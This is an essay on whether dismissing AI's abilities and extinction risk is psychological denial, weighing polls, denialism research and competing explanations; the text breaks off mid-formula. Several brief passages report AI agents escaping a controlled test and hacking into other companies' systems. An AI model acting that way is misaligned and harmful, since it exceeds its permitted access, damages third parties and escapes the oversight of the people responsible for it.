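# Is dismissal of AI and its risks a form of denial? Psychological explanations and how to test them

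## What people say about AI, and what "denial" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers broadly to computer systems that do work only people could do until recently, such as writing, programming, translating and diagnosing. Since 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the public argument about AI has largely been about how much these systems will be able to do and whether they could cause grave harm, up to human extinction. Some people dismiss both concerns. Those who are alarmed often attribute this to denial, meaning that the other side finds the prospect too upsetting to face. That is a claim about other people's minds, and there are simpler explanations for what those people say.

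Suppose a man named Owen says of AI, "It's just autocomplete, it will never do real work, and the doom talk is marketing." The comparison to autocomplete, the phone feature that guesses the next word, has a basis, since chatbots run on language models, which are programs that build up text by predicting one piece after another. Owen's other two claims go well beyond how the software works. Saying that AI will never do real work is capability dismissal, which means flatly rejecting the claim that AI systems can do, or will soon do, much of importance. Calling the doom talk marketing is risk dismissal, which means flatly rejecting, whatever one thinks of AI's abilities, the claim that it could cause grave harm, up to human extinction.

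People who doubt AI's abilities often dismiss its risks too, because a weak system doesn't seem dangerous. But a person can easily hold one view without the other. A programmer who expects AI to take over most office work may still find talk of extinction silly, and someone who thinks chatbots are useless may worry a good deal about an army relying on one.

Ordinary doubt differs from both because it involves an estimate. A doubter might put the chance of catastrophe at two per cent, or think useful AI is thirty years off and be able to name a result that would change her mind. Owen gives no estimate and says "never" and "just" instead.

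### Denial and the terms around it

The term "denial" comes from clinical psychology. *Denial as a cognitive mechanism* (Haase, 2024) describes denial in the strict sense as acting as if something did not exist. For example, a cancer patient looks in the mirror at a large tumour on his face, says he sees nothing there and does not go to a doctor. His motive is emotional, and he is unaware of it. Haase adds that denial can help. Patients who shut out their feelings just after a cancer diagnosis tended to keep to their treatment and report less distress months later, whereas people who habitually rely on denial tend to put off seeing a doctor.

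In public debate, "denial" is used more loosely to mean failing to accept a well-supported claim because accepting it would be painful. Anyone who accuses a person of denial therefore has to show that the claim is well supported, that the person does not accept it, and that the pain of accepting it is the reason. Owen's remark shows only that he does not accept the claim.

People often confuse denial with motivated reasoning, wishful thinking and information avoidance. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, whatever the reason for wanting it. A shareholder in an AI company who finds fault with every report of weak results does this, and so does an illustrator who hates image generators and finds fault with every report of strong ones. Neither has to be afraid to reason this way. Wishful thinking is a kind of motivated reasoning in which people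 judge an outcome less likely because it is unwelcome. Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something free and useful because the answer might hurt. A man who never reads about what current systems can do, for fear of what it would mean for his job, keeps himself uninformed about AI but may not believe anything false about it.

The fullest account of denial comes from sociology. Stanley Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001) tries to explain how people who know about torture, massacre and famine carry on as if they did not know. Cohen, who grew up in South Africa under apartheid and later studied allegations of torture in Israel, sorted denials by what the person denies.

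Literal denial is claiming that something did not happen or is not true. According to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, OpenAI disclosed over the summer of 2026 that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Someone who says the agents never did this is denying it literally.

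In interpretive denial, a person accepts that an event happened but describes it as something else. Cohen's examples are official ones, such as calling the killing of civilians "collateral damage". In the OpenAI case, the equivalent would be "that was a badly built test, you can't call it an attack". Owen's "just autocomplete" has the same form. He can accept that a chatbot wrote a working program because he has classed the program as unimportant.

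Implicatory denial is accepting a fact while refusing its moral, emotional or practical consequences. An example is someone who says, "Yes, it could well kill us all, but what can an ordinary person do?", then changes the subject and gives it no more thought.

Cohen warns that a denial may be true, a point that people who borrow his scheme tend to leave out. Governments sometimes deny a massacre because there was no massacre, and a bystander who says there is nothing he can do may be right. Likewise, if the AI test really was badly built, the person who says so is correcting the record. Classifying a remark as one of Cohen's three forms of denial doesn't establish whether it is true.

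He also describes what he calls the denial paradox. To call someone's "I didn't know" a denial, we must assume that she did know, at some level. With an atrocity, there is an event she could know about, but with a future catastrophe there are only forecasts and arguments. Owen cannot secretly know that AI will end badly, because nobody knows that. At most, he might half-notice that the arguments are better than he admits, or feel a dread that he pushes away. Anyone who accuses him of denial needs evidence of one or the other.

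### Denialism, and why the word fits AI badly

Denialism is a separate charge, meaning the organised or habitual rejection of established findings by recognisable rhetorical methods. It concerns how people argue, so an observer can check for it without knowing what anybody feels. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009), a short article on public health, is the usual reference. It takes its definition from the brothers Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, who say that denialists use rhetoric to create the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none, in order to reject something on which scientists agree. The article describes five tactics and says that denialists use some or all of them together.

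1. **Conspiracy.** Scientists agree, the denialist says, because they have colluded, and peer review is how they suppress dissent.
2. **Fake experts.** People with views far outside established knowledge pose as authorities, often while their allies smear the real ones. In 1974 an executive at the tobacco company R J Reynolds devised a system for scoring scientists by how far they supported the industry.
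3. **Selectivity.** The denialist leans on an isolated paper, or attacks the weakest paper on the other side as if the whole field rested on it. Campaigners against vaccination went on citing a 1998 article about 12 children after 10 of its 13 authors had retracted the suggested link with autism.
4. **Impossible expectations.** Philip Morris, another tobacco company, promoted a standard in the early 1990s under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would not have counted as strong evidence of cause. An exposure could have doubled the odds of a disease and still have passed as unproven.
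5. **Misrepresentation and logical fallacies.** These include straw men, red herrings and false analogies. Pro-smoking groups made much of Hitler's support for some anti-smoking campaigns.

"The doom talk is marketing" looks a little like the conspiracy mark, since it explains a warning by the motives of whoever gives it. But the match is weak. AI companies do have something to sell, and Diethelm and McKee grant that conspiracies occur but find it incredible that one could include an entire scientific community. Marketing also explains some warnings better than others. It might explain why a chief executive says that his product is dangerously powerful, but it is a less plausible explanation for the researcher at Anthropic, another large AI company, who, as The Straits Times reported, publicly quit in September 2026 because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity.

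A larger difficulty is that the definition presupposes a scientific consensus, and there is none on the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A person who rejects the prediction that AI will cause human extinction is therefore not a denialist in Diethelm and McKee's sense, though someone who insisted that no AI system had ever written a working program might be, because the public record shows otherwise.

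The same two researchers, who by then listed six features, later objected that the British government was calling critics of its economic policy "deficit deniers" when those critics included several Nobel laureates (McKee and Diethelm, 2010). They argued that sceptics, unlike deniers, will change their minds when new evidence arrives. This is a fair test, but it takes time, and one sentence from Owen is not enough to apply it.

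### How many people dismiss the risk

Polls suggest that few people dismiss the risks of AI. The best baseline is Yahoo/YouGov (2025), because it was conducted almost a year before the events of September 2026, which affected what people had heard. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. Three other polls from around then included a direct question about the end of humanity. Politico commissioned one from the London firm Public First. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers it, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives more detail. Quinnipiac University published another, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), at the end of the month. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for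 society, oppose more data centers* covers the latest, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Date and sample | What people judged | Alarmed answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% together, after rounding) | 32% not very likely, 14% not likely at all |
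| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk | 37% saw a lower risk or had no view |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat | 14% not so concerned, 11% not concerned at all |
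| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026; US adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | How high the risk of human extinction from AI's growth is | 33% high risk | 67% saw a lower risk or gave no answer |

The rise from 53% to 73% doesn't show that people changed their minds over the year, because the two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about concern and Yahoo/YouGov about likelihood, and people can be concerned about something they think is improbable, as most people who buy fire insurance are. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will destroy".

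Few people chose the most dismissive answer under either wording, 14% in one poll and 11% in the other. The share is somewhat higher when the question does not mention AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 19% were not at all concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and another 26% were not very concerned. Some people who answer "not very likely" would no doubt dismiss the idea in casual conversation, so the true share of risk dismissers could be larger than the bottom category. Even if all of them dismissed the risk as Owen does, the two groups together would make up less than half the public in the Yahoo/YouGov poll.

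The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". *The motivations behind science denial*, an article on the rejection of science in general, describes a minority who distrust scientists but can still influence policy because they are vocal.

I would not rely too heavily on the alarmed answers either. Yahoo/YouGov asked the same respondents about several predictions, and 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. With no "not sure" option, at least 24% must have called both likely. The two predictions are not strictly contradictory, but it is odd to believe both, and many people were probably giving a first reaction.

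Poll questions about how people feel about AI don't measure whether they believe it could cause extinction. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found more concern than excitement in a poll released on 30 March 2026. Owen could easily be among the concerned. People worry about jobs, hacking and fake videos, and 59% of the Yahoo/YouGov sample said they saw AI-made content too often. Someone can have these complaints about AI and still think the talk of extinction is nonsense.

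### Doubt about what AI can do

The extinction questions don't show whether people think AI is capable, so pollsters also have to ask about particular tasks. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* asked respondents to compare AI a decade from now with people who do each task professionally.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI somewhat worse | AI much worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 57% | 19% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
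| Creating software | 44% | 20% | 9% | 10% | 17% |
| Conducting scientific research | 34% | 22% | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| Creating visual art | 28% | 24% | 14% | 21% | 13% |
| Driving cars | 23% | 23% | 21% | 21% | 14% |

So the share of doubters depends heavily on the task. About one person in seven expects AI to be worse than a professional translator, and about two in five expect it to be worse than a professional driver. The claim "It will never do real work" doesn't distinguish between these tasks, and neither would a single question about whether AI is overhyped. Users' experience is evidence against the most absolute version of the claim. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58% had used a chatbot, and of those, 85% found chatbots helpful and 5% not helpful at all. But people who think chatbots are useless may never have tried one,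 or may have given up early.

Compared with expert forecasts, the public does not look especially dismissive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey, held between 20 April and 11 May, that asked when artificial general intelligence would exist. The survey used a demanding definition, AI that outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert's year was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The closest figure for the public comes from the Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which 64% thought AI would probably be able to do any intellectual task a human can, with no date specified. The 64% is a share of people and the experts' 80% is a probability,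 so the two numbers show only that neither group rules out such AI.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 and growth in US output of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. The public and experts differ more on whether AI will be good for people. Elon University's *Poll* (2025) surveyed 1,005 US adults in July 2025. They were considerably more pessimistic than several hundred experts about how AI would affect human curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to say they did not know.

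Expert forecasts are an imperfect standard for comparison. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, cites the institute's earlier finding that specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests. The institute also had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, after an outside critic explained an error in how it had treated a question that asked panellists to predict one another's answers.

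Still, Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A person who thinks those executives are exaggerating agrees with many experts and is not dismissing anything. That is not true of Owen's "never." It is also not true of a blanket rejection of grave harm, since experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050.

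### Worry that leads to nothing

One adult in five told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was very likely to destroy humanity, but very few people live as though they believed that. People do support policies to limit the risk when pollsters propose them. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, although most feared AI models would act on their own to harm humans. This was partly because they thought the country had to compete with China.

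Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what people would do. People who say they expect disaster but carry on as before may be in implicatory denial. They may also have sensibly decided that nothing they could do would help, or they may not have meant their answer very seriously. None of these amounts to dismissing the risk, so an explanation of Owen's scoffing will not explain why they don't act.

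Owen's remark fits at least four explanations. On the avoidance account, people dismiss AI because the prospect it raises is too upsetting to accept. Only this account is a charge of denial. On the error account, people misjudge AI because they lack information or estimate badly, without any wish influencing their judgment. Owen, for example, may have tried one bad chatbot years ago and never gone back. On the hostility account, people dismiss AI because they dislike it, distrust its makers or follow their group. This is plausible, given that 74% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll said they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. On the disagreement account, people have weighed the arguments and found them weak.

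## The case that dismissal is a way to avoid an upsetting prospect

The British mathematician Alan Turing described an early version of the avoidance account in 1950, when he considered nine objections to his argument that machines might one day think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was roughly that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we had better hope and believe that there can be none. Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought the feeling affected most people who considered the question. In his view, they dreaded losing their place above the rest of creation, and preferred to believe that humans are necessarily superior because then nothing could displace them. He expected intellectuals to feel this most, since they value the power of thinking so highly. He didn't think the objection needed refuting and suggested consoling the people who held it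 instead.

Turing thought avoidance explained only some of his critics. Others said that a machine would never be kind, fall in love or do anything really new, and he thought they had generalised wrongly from experience. They had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that.

Later writers applied the same idea to doubts about danger. In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, surveyed scepticism about AI risk, compared it with other kinds of scientific scepticism and looked for its causes. Two years later Igor Ivanov tried to explain such scepticism with five invented characters, including Alan, a manager who dismisses the risk because AI is making him rich. Ada, a young researcher, drops her slides on extinction after hearing two confident men say there is nothing to worry about. Dario, a podcast host, cannot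 picture how the catastrophe would happen, and Eli, a programmer, thinks the people who warn of it are overwrought activists.

Only the fifth character, a respected scientist called Joep, fits the avoidance account. As a child he coped with an unloving mother by telling himself that everything was good, and he does the same with AI. When a journalist asks whether he is worried, he gets annoyed, calls the worriers Luddites and brings up a prediction that one of them got wrong. He is still rehearsing his arguments after the interview. This is a fair picture of what denial might be like for the person in it, but an observer would see only a scientist who gave several reasons and lost his temper. The reader can tell that Joep is in denial only because Ivanov describes his childhood. Ivanov adds that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk, which he leaves aside.

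### Bengio's account of himself

Yoshua Bengio's testimony is better evidence, because he is a real person talking about himself. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, helped make today's chatbots possible. He began warning of catastrophe in 2023, 37 years into his career. That May, the BBC ran a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he never said this. He had told the BBC that the subject was emotionally hard for people who, like him, had built a career and an identity around doing something good for humanity.

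Some years earlier Bengio had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio followed the reasoning but had not taken in emotionally what it meant for him. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He thinks other researchers do the same. Most people want to see themselves as good, and it hurts to suspect that they have helped build something destructive, so human nature leads them towards "brushing aside these thoughts or finding comfort in reassuring arguments". He told Time that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

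But Bengio also gives a reason for his long calm that doesn't involve wishful thinking. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4, which followed, showed progress in reasoning. He then cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Anyone who had misjudged the pace of a technology and changed their mind when the evidence came in would give the same account.

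The two reasons are hard to reconcile, because avoidance requires some distress and Bengio says he hardly felt a threat before 2023. He may have been calm because he avoided thinking about the risk, or he may simply not have been alarmed enough to think about it. He was also recalling his earlier state of mind after changing his views, which people do badly. His testimony makes it plausible that avoidance kept him from dwelling on the risk, but it is weaker evidence that avoidance caused his mistaken forecast.

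In another interview with Time, Bengio attributed some people's resistance to attachment to their own cause rather than to avoidance. He said that people who have fought for one cause for years may feel, when somebody raises a different one, that everyone should be talking about theirs.

### Who describes a mechanism and who only uses the word

Since 2025, the word "denial" has become common in writing about AI, but few writers who use it explain what happens in the denier's mind.

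Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who heads an AI company, wrote in VentureBeat in late 2025 that the public had fallen into a collective state of denial. He thinks people are disturbed by the prospect that humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy", and that they defend themselves by accepting the story that AI is a bubble and its output "slop". His evidence is mainly about AI rather than about the people who dismiss it. He cites a McKinsey finding that 20% of organisations already get tangible value from generative AI and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had increased their AI investment in 2025. If he interprets these figures correctly, the people who call AI a bubble are mistaken, but that doesn't show that they are frightened. The fear he reports is among experts, who accept that AI is advancing quickly and feel overwhelmed by it.

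Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose the most explicit mechanism in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how campaigners could win public support for AI regulation. They rely on terror management theory, which holds in social psychology that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people keep the anxiety down by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They therefore expect most people to notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book on AI, and then to dismiss it.

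Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which would move people to act. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about human extinction came last. The low ranking of the extinction messages is weak evidence of avoidance, because the test did not measure distress or belief. People may also have found these messages implausible or vague. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two similar explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

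Mortality avoidance does not explain the rest of the ranking well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, although both concern mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security helped the weapons messages. Messages about children were among the strongest, even though people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. If reminders of death put people off, these messages should have done poorly too. The polls also don't show that most of the public dismisses the danger.

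Other writers use the language of denial without explaining the psychology. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes articles that call AI incompetent, articles that call it a "stochastic parrot" which repeats likely words without understanding them, and articles that say it will have little economic effect. He calls these "little more than cope" and warns against burying one's head in the sand, but he doesn't say how the coping works. He also admits that he finds it hard to act on his own beliefs about AI, because he is not a programmer, doesn't know the best people to talk to and gets little response to articles on the subject. These reasons are a more plausible explanation than denial, though a hostile reader could call his inaction denial too.

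The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), compares left-wing dismissal of AI with right-wing dismissal of climate change. He accuses the left of acting as if shouting "no" loudly enough would make the future go away. But most of his explanations concern information. He says many sceptics tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it fail at a limerick and never went back, journalists neglected the story, and left-wing media passed on a misleading statistic about failed corporate projects. These causes fit the error account, or the hostility account where people trust only their own side's newspapers.

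In September 2026, *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). The article opens with events including break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a researcher's public resignation. The text under the headline advises readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. If fear makes people dismiss AI, as the avoidance account claims, advising them to be afraid could produce more deniers.

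### The stages of grief

Rosenberg supports his diagnosis by calling denial the first stage of grief. The idea comes from Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, a psychiatrist who worked with dying patients and named five stages in her book *On Death and Dying* (1969): denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Applying it to AI is a factual claim, which implies that people who dismiss AI are responding to a loss and that their disbelief should come early and later give way to something else.

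Research on bereavement gives the stages only partial support. Paul Maciejewski and colleagues, who studied 233 bereaved people during the two years after a death, reported in 2007 that acceptance, rather than disbelief, was the most common response from the start. The strongest painful feeling was yearning, which is not one of Kübler-Ross's five stages. Disbelief did peak before anger and depression, which gives the order of the stages some support. But Owen has only heard a forecast, while the people in the study knew that someone had died. He may doubt the forecast for the same reasons that people doubt other forecasts. Rosenberg also gives no example of a person who passed from denial of AI to a later stage.

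The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton uses the scheme more cautiously in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*. He says his stages come in no particular order and are a typology, not a psychological diagnosis. He classes people who call AI "glorified autocomplete" as in denial, those who want to resist it as angry, those who hope to control it through laws and ethics as bargaining, and those who expect extinction as depressed. Owen would count as grieving, but so would a senator drafting a safety bill and a researcher who resigns in alarm. Since nearly everyone in the argument counts as grieving, grief can't explain why Owen dismisses AI when the others take it seriously.

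### How avoidance would work

None of these writers sets out the whole process. Their remarks can be assembled into one, though, and this is the best version of the account:

1. **A prospect causes distress.** Owen reads that AI may take his job or kill his children, and feels dread.
2. **He feels unable to act on it.** He doesn't work at an AI company or write laws, and nothing he could do next week would make a difference.
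3. **He handles evidence differently.** He skips the article about a system that did something new and reads to the end the one about a chatbot that could not count. He wants proof beyond doubt that AI is dangerous, but a single expert's reassurance satisfies him that it is safe.
4. **He reaches a comforting belief.** It is just autocomplete, and the doom talk is marketing.
5. **His distress falls.** The relief rewards him for looking away, so he is likelier to do it the next time.

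The sense of helplessness matters because fear often leads people to do something useful instead of denying the danger. Someone who smells smoke and can reach the door doesn't usually convince herself that there is no fire. When Bengio became alarmed, he could read the safety research and sign a public letter alongside others in his field, but Owen has fewer ways to respond. If this part of the account is right, people should be more willing to accept the danger when they are given something effective to do about it.

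The process would also explain why Owen says "never". A two per cent chance of catastrophe is still upsetting when the catastrophe is everyone's death, so moderate doubt would bring him little relief. Only a flat rejection lets him stop thinking about it. Under the other accounts, his certainty is overconfidence or just the way people talk. Both are common, but the avoidance account also explains why he would be certain about this subject in particular.

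Distress and helplessness do not always lead to disbelief. One reader who replied to Bregman believed the warning but described feeling like a deer in headlights, aware of what was coming and unable to move. The avoidance account therefore also needs to explain why some people in that state talk themselves out of believing in the danger while others stay frightened.

### What people might be avoiding

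Turing and Rosenberg think that people dread losing their superiority. Trippenbach and colleagues point to death instead, and Bengio points to guilt. A fourth possibility is that people dread losing their work. Each hypothesis predicts dismissal in different people.

| Upsetting prospect | Who should dismiss AI most | What they should dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Death | People who fear death most, or have just had a reminder of it | The risk. An AI that writes software is no reminder of death |
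| Loss of human superiority | People who take pride in their intelligence or creativity | The capability. A brilliant but harmless AI is just as unwelcome |
| Loss of work | People whose jobs AI could do, such as translators | The capability, above all in their own line of work |
| Guilt over one's own work | AI researchers, company staff and investors | The risk. They know what the systems can do |

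The idea that people dismiss AI because they dread losing their superiority has some anecdotal support. Mounk and Bregman complain mostly about dismissal by writers, journalists and academics, the people Turing expected to mind most. But writers and academics also publish their opinions, so their dismissals are easier to find than other people's. Many of them also share a political outlook, which makes it hard to tell whether they dismiss AI out of wounded pride or group loyalty.

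Evidence on job loss weighs against the idea that people dismiss AI to avoid an upsetting prospect. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People with lower incomes were more concerned, and 60% of students feared that they would struggle to find work. These groups have a lot to lose, and they report worry more than disbelief. Perhaps they worry rather than dismiss the threat because they don't feel helpless. In the focus groups, people often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Some may also expect AI to do their job badly and fear that an employer will use it anyway.

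Guilt could explain why experts with the same evidence disagree, the puzzle that led Bengio to write about his own mind. But it does not fit many insiders. Futrelle quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Hubinger has as much reason for guilt as anyone, yet he states the danger publicly. Guilt is also hard to separate from financial interest, since both could influence people who build AI for a living. Studying a retired researcher who owns no shares would help separate them, because she could still feel guilty about her life's work but would no longer profit from dismissing the risk.

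Owen dismisses both AI's abilities and its dangers, so any of these fears could explain half of what he says. Anyone who wants to explain his views this way should name the fear before looking at his opinions, because it is too easy to find one that fits afterwards.

### The signs that people take as proof

Because nobody can observe Owen's dread directly, people who make the charge of denial point to how sceptics behave, especially to objections that change as AI improves. According to Bregman, sceptics first said that AI was autocomplete, then that it could imitate but would never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that businesses used it but the economics did not add up. Bratton describes a similar pattern called "the Marcus Loop", after Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, the method behind chatbots. A person says that something is impossible. When it happens,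 he says that it doesn't count, then that it will soon fail, and finally that it is bad for society.

Bregman's sequence may describe different people who have each held one opinion all along. It begins with critics such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 2023 called chatbots engines for pattern matching, and ends with people who expect the data centres to lose money. Even if one person did move through the sequence, a reasonable sceptic also gives up a refuted claim and keeps a narrower one. Mounk does much the same on the other side. He notes that some observers expected ChatGPT to devastate office work immediately and that this has not happened, and he attributes the delay to regulation and the slowness of organisations. He may be right, and changing his argument to fit the facts is not a sign of denial either.

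It is more suspicious when all of someone's reasons change but their conclusion stays the same. That is good evidence of motivated reasoning, but it doesn't show what the motive is. Bratton names two motives other than dread. Some critics made high-stakes intellectual bets against deep learning and won't admit that they lost. Others deny that AI is real because they oppose the corporations that make it.

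Owen may simply have learned his phrase from others. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces the autocomplete view to the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", and describes how it spread through left-wing magazines and social media. The view was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were less capable. If Owen picked it up then from people he trusted and hasn't checked it since, he could keep repeating it without any fear of AI.

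Refusing to try the tools looks more like avoidance, since a chatbot is often free and a sceptic would learn something from an hour with one. Mounk gives the example of Jia Tolentino, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that she had never used ChatGPT. Her stated reason was disgust: she found AI "frankly gross" and objected that it hides bias, makes things up and leaves its users lonelier. The hostility account explains her refusal at least as well, since people often avoid things they object to. Tolentino had also written a long essay about AI, which would be surprising if she couldn't bear to think about it. Other people may not use the tools because they have judged them useless or don't have permission. According to Bregman, the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

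Anger is the weakest of these signs. Joep's irritation revealed his fear, but people also get irritated when they repeatedly hear a claim they consider silly, or when somebody tells them they are in denial. Many also have grounds for resentment. In the survey that Trippenbach and colleagues use, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Bratton points out that some critics claim both that AI is not real and that it must be stopped at all costs. Hostility easily explains this combination, since both claims attack something the speaker dislikes, but avoidance does not, since a person who wants reassurance has no reason to add that AI is dangerous.

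Timing could be the best evidence of the four. If people dismiss AI to escape dread, they should do it more when AI becomes more alarming. Rosenberg dates the turn in public opinion to the summer of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to mixed reviews. He says these came mostly from casual users who judged the model by its surface flaws. By his account, then, dismissal grew after a disappointment, and people who were simply forming an opinion from what they saw would have reacted the same way. Rosenberg could answer that people were already frightened and seized on the first excuse to dismiss AI, but he would need evidence of that earlier fear.

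The summer of 2026 was a better occasion to look for the effect, because the news was alarming. Yet the most dismissive answer was about as rare in Quinnipiac's September poll as in Yahoo/YouGov's the previous October. The polls used different wording, but they show no sign of a surge in dismissal. The Indian Express' editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, published that September, did describe widespread indifference. It blamed "the banality of risk", arguing that after decades of nuclear weapons, floods and melting glaciers, people are no longer impressed by one more way for the world to end. Someone who feels this way may dismiss warnings about AI as readily as Owen does, but without any distress to escape from.

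## Explanations that need no dread: ignorance, misjudgement, dislike and group loyalty

People often misjudge things that don't frighten them, and on the error account, dismissing AI is the same kind of mistake. Owen has either seen too little of what AI can do or drawn the wrong conclusion from what he saw. He might misjudge batteries or tunnelling machines in the same way.

Someone who dismisses AI may have the wrong AI in mind. Companies tend to give away weaker chatbots than the ones they sell, and anyone who gave up on a free one in 2023 has missed several years of improvement. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), by Davies and Roy-Stang of Carleton University, reviews how known errors of judgment might affect people's views of advanced AI. It attributes this kind of mistake to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a whole category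 by one familiar example. A policymaker who pictures the free version of ChatGPT, for instance, could overlook dangers from very different systems, including ones that nobody has built yet.

People also had different expectations of computers. Programmers knew that a computer could multiply enormous numbers but had great trouble telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, so a program that understood an informal request surprised them. Someone who had been talking to his phone's voice assistant for ten years, without wondering how it worked, might think ChatGPT was a slightly better version of it.

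If Owen dismisses AI only because he lacks information, he should be fairly easy to persuade. An hour with a current system would give him that information.

### Judging AI as if it were a person

More experience doesn't always help, because people can misread what they see. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, and easy ones to be easy. ChatGPT has passed a business-school exam but also miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A person who couldn't count three letters would fail the exam, so someone who sees the strawberry mistake could naturally conclude that ChatGPT isn't much good at anything.

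It makes sense to doubt a person's ability when they get an easy problem wrong. Suppose strong mathematicians get 1% of easy sums and 50% of hard problems wrong, while weak ones get 20% and 90% wrong, and a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak. If she gets an easy sum wrong, the chance that she is strong falls to 1 in 21, or about 5%. If she gets a hard problem wrong, it falls only to 50 in 140, or about 36%.

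This reasoning goes wrong when a system finds different things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux express the error in a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

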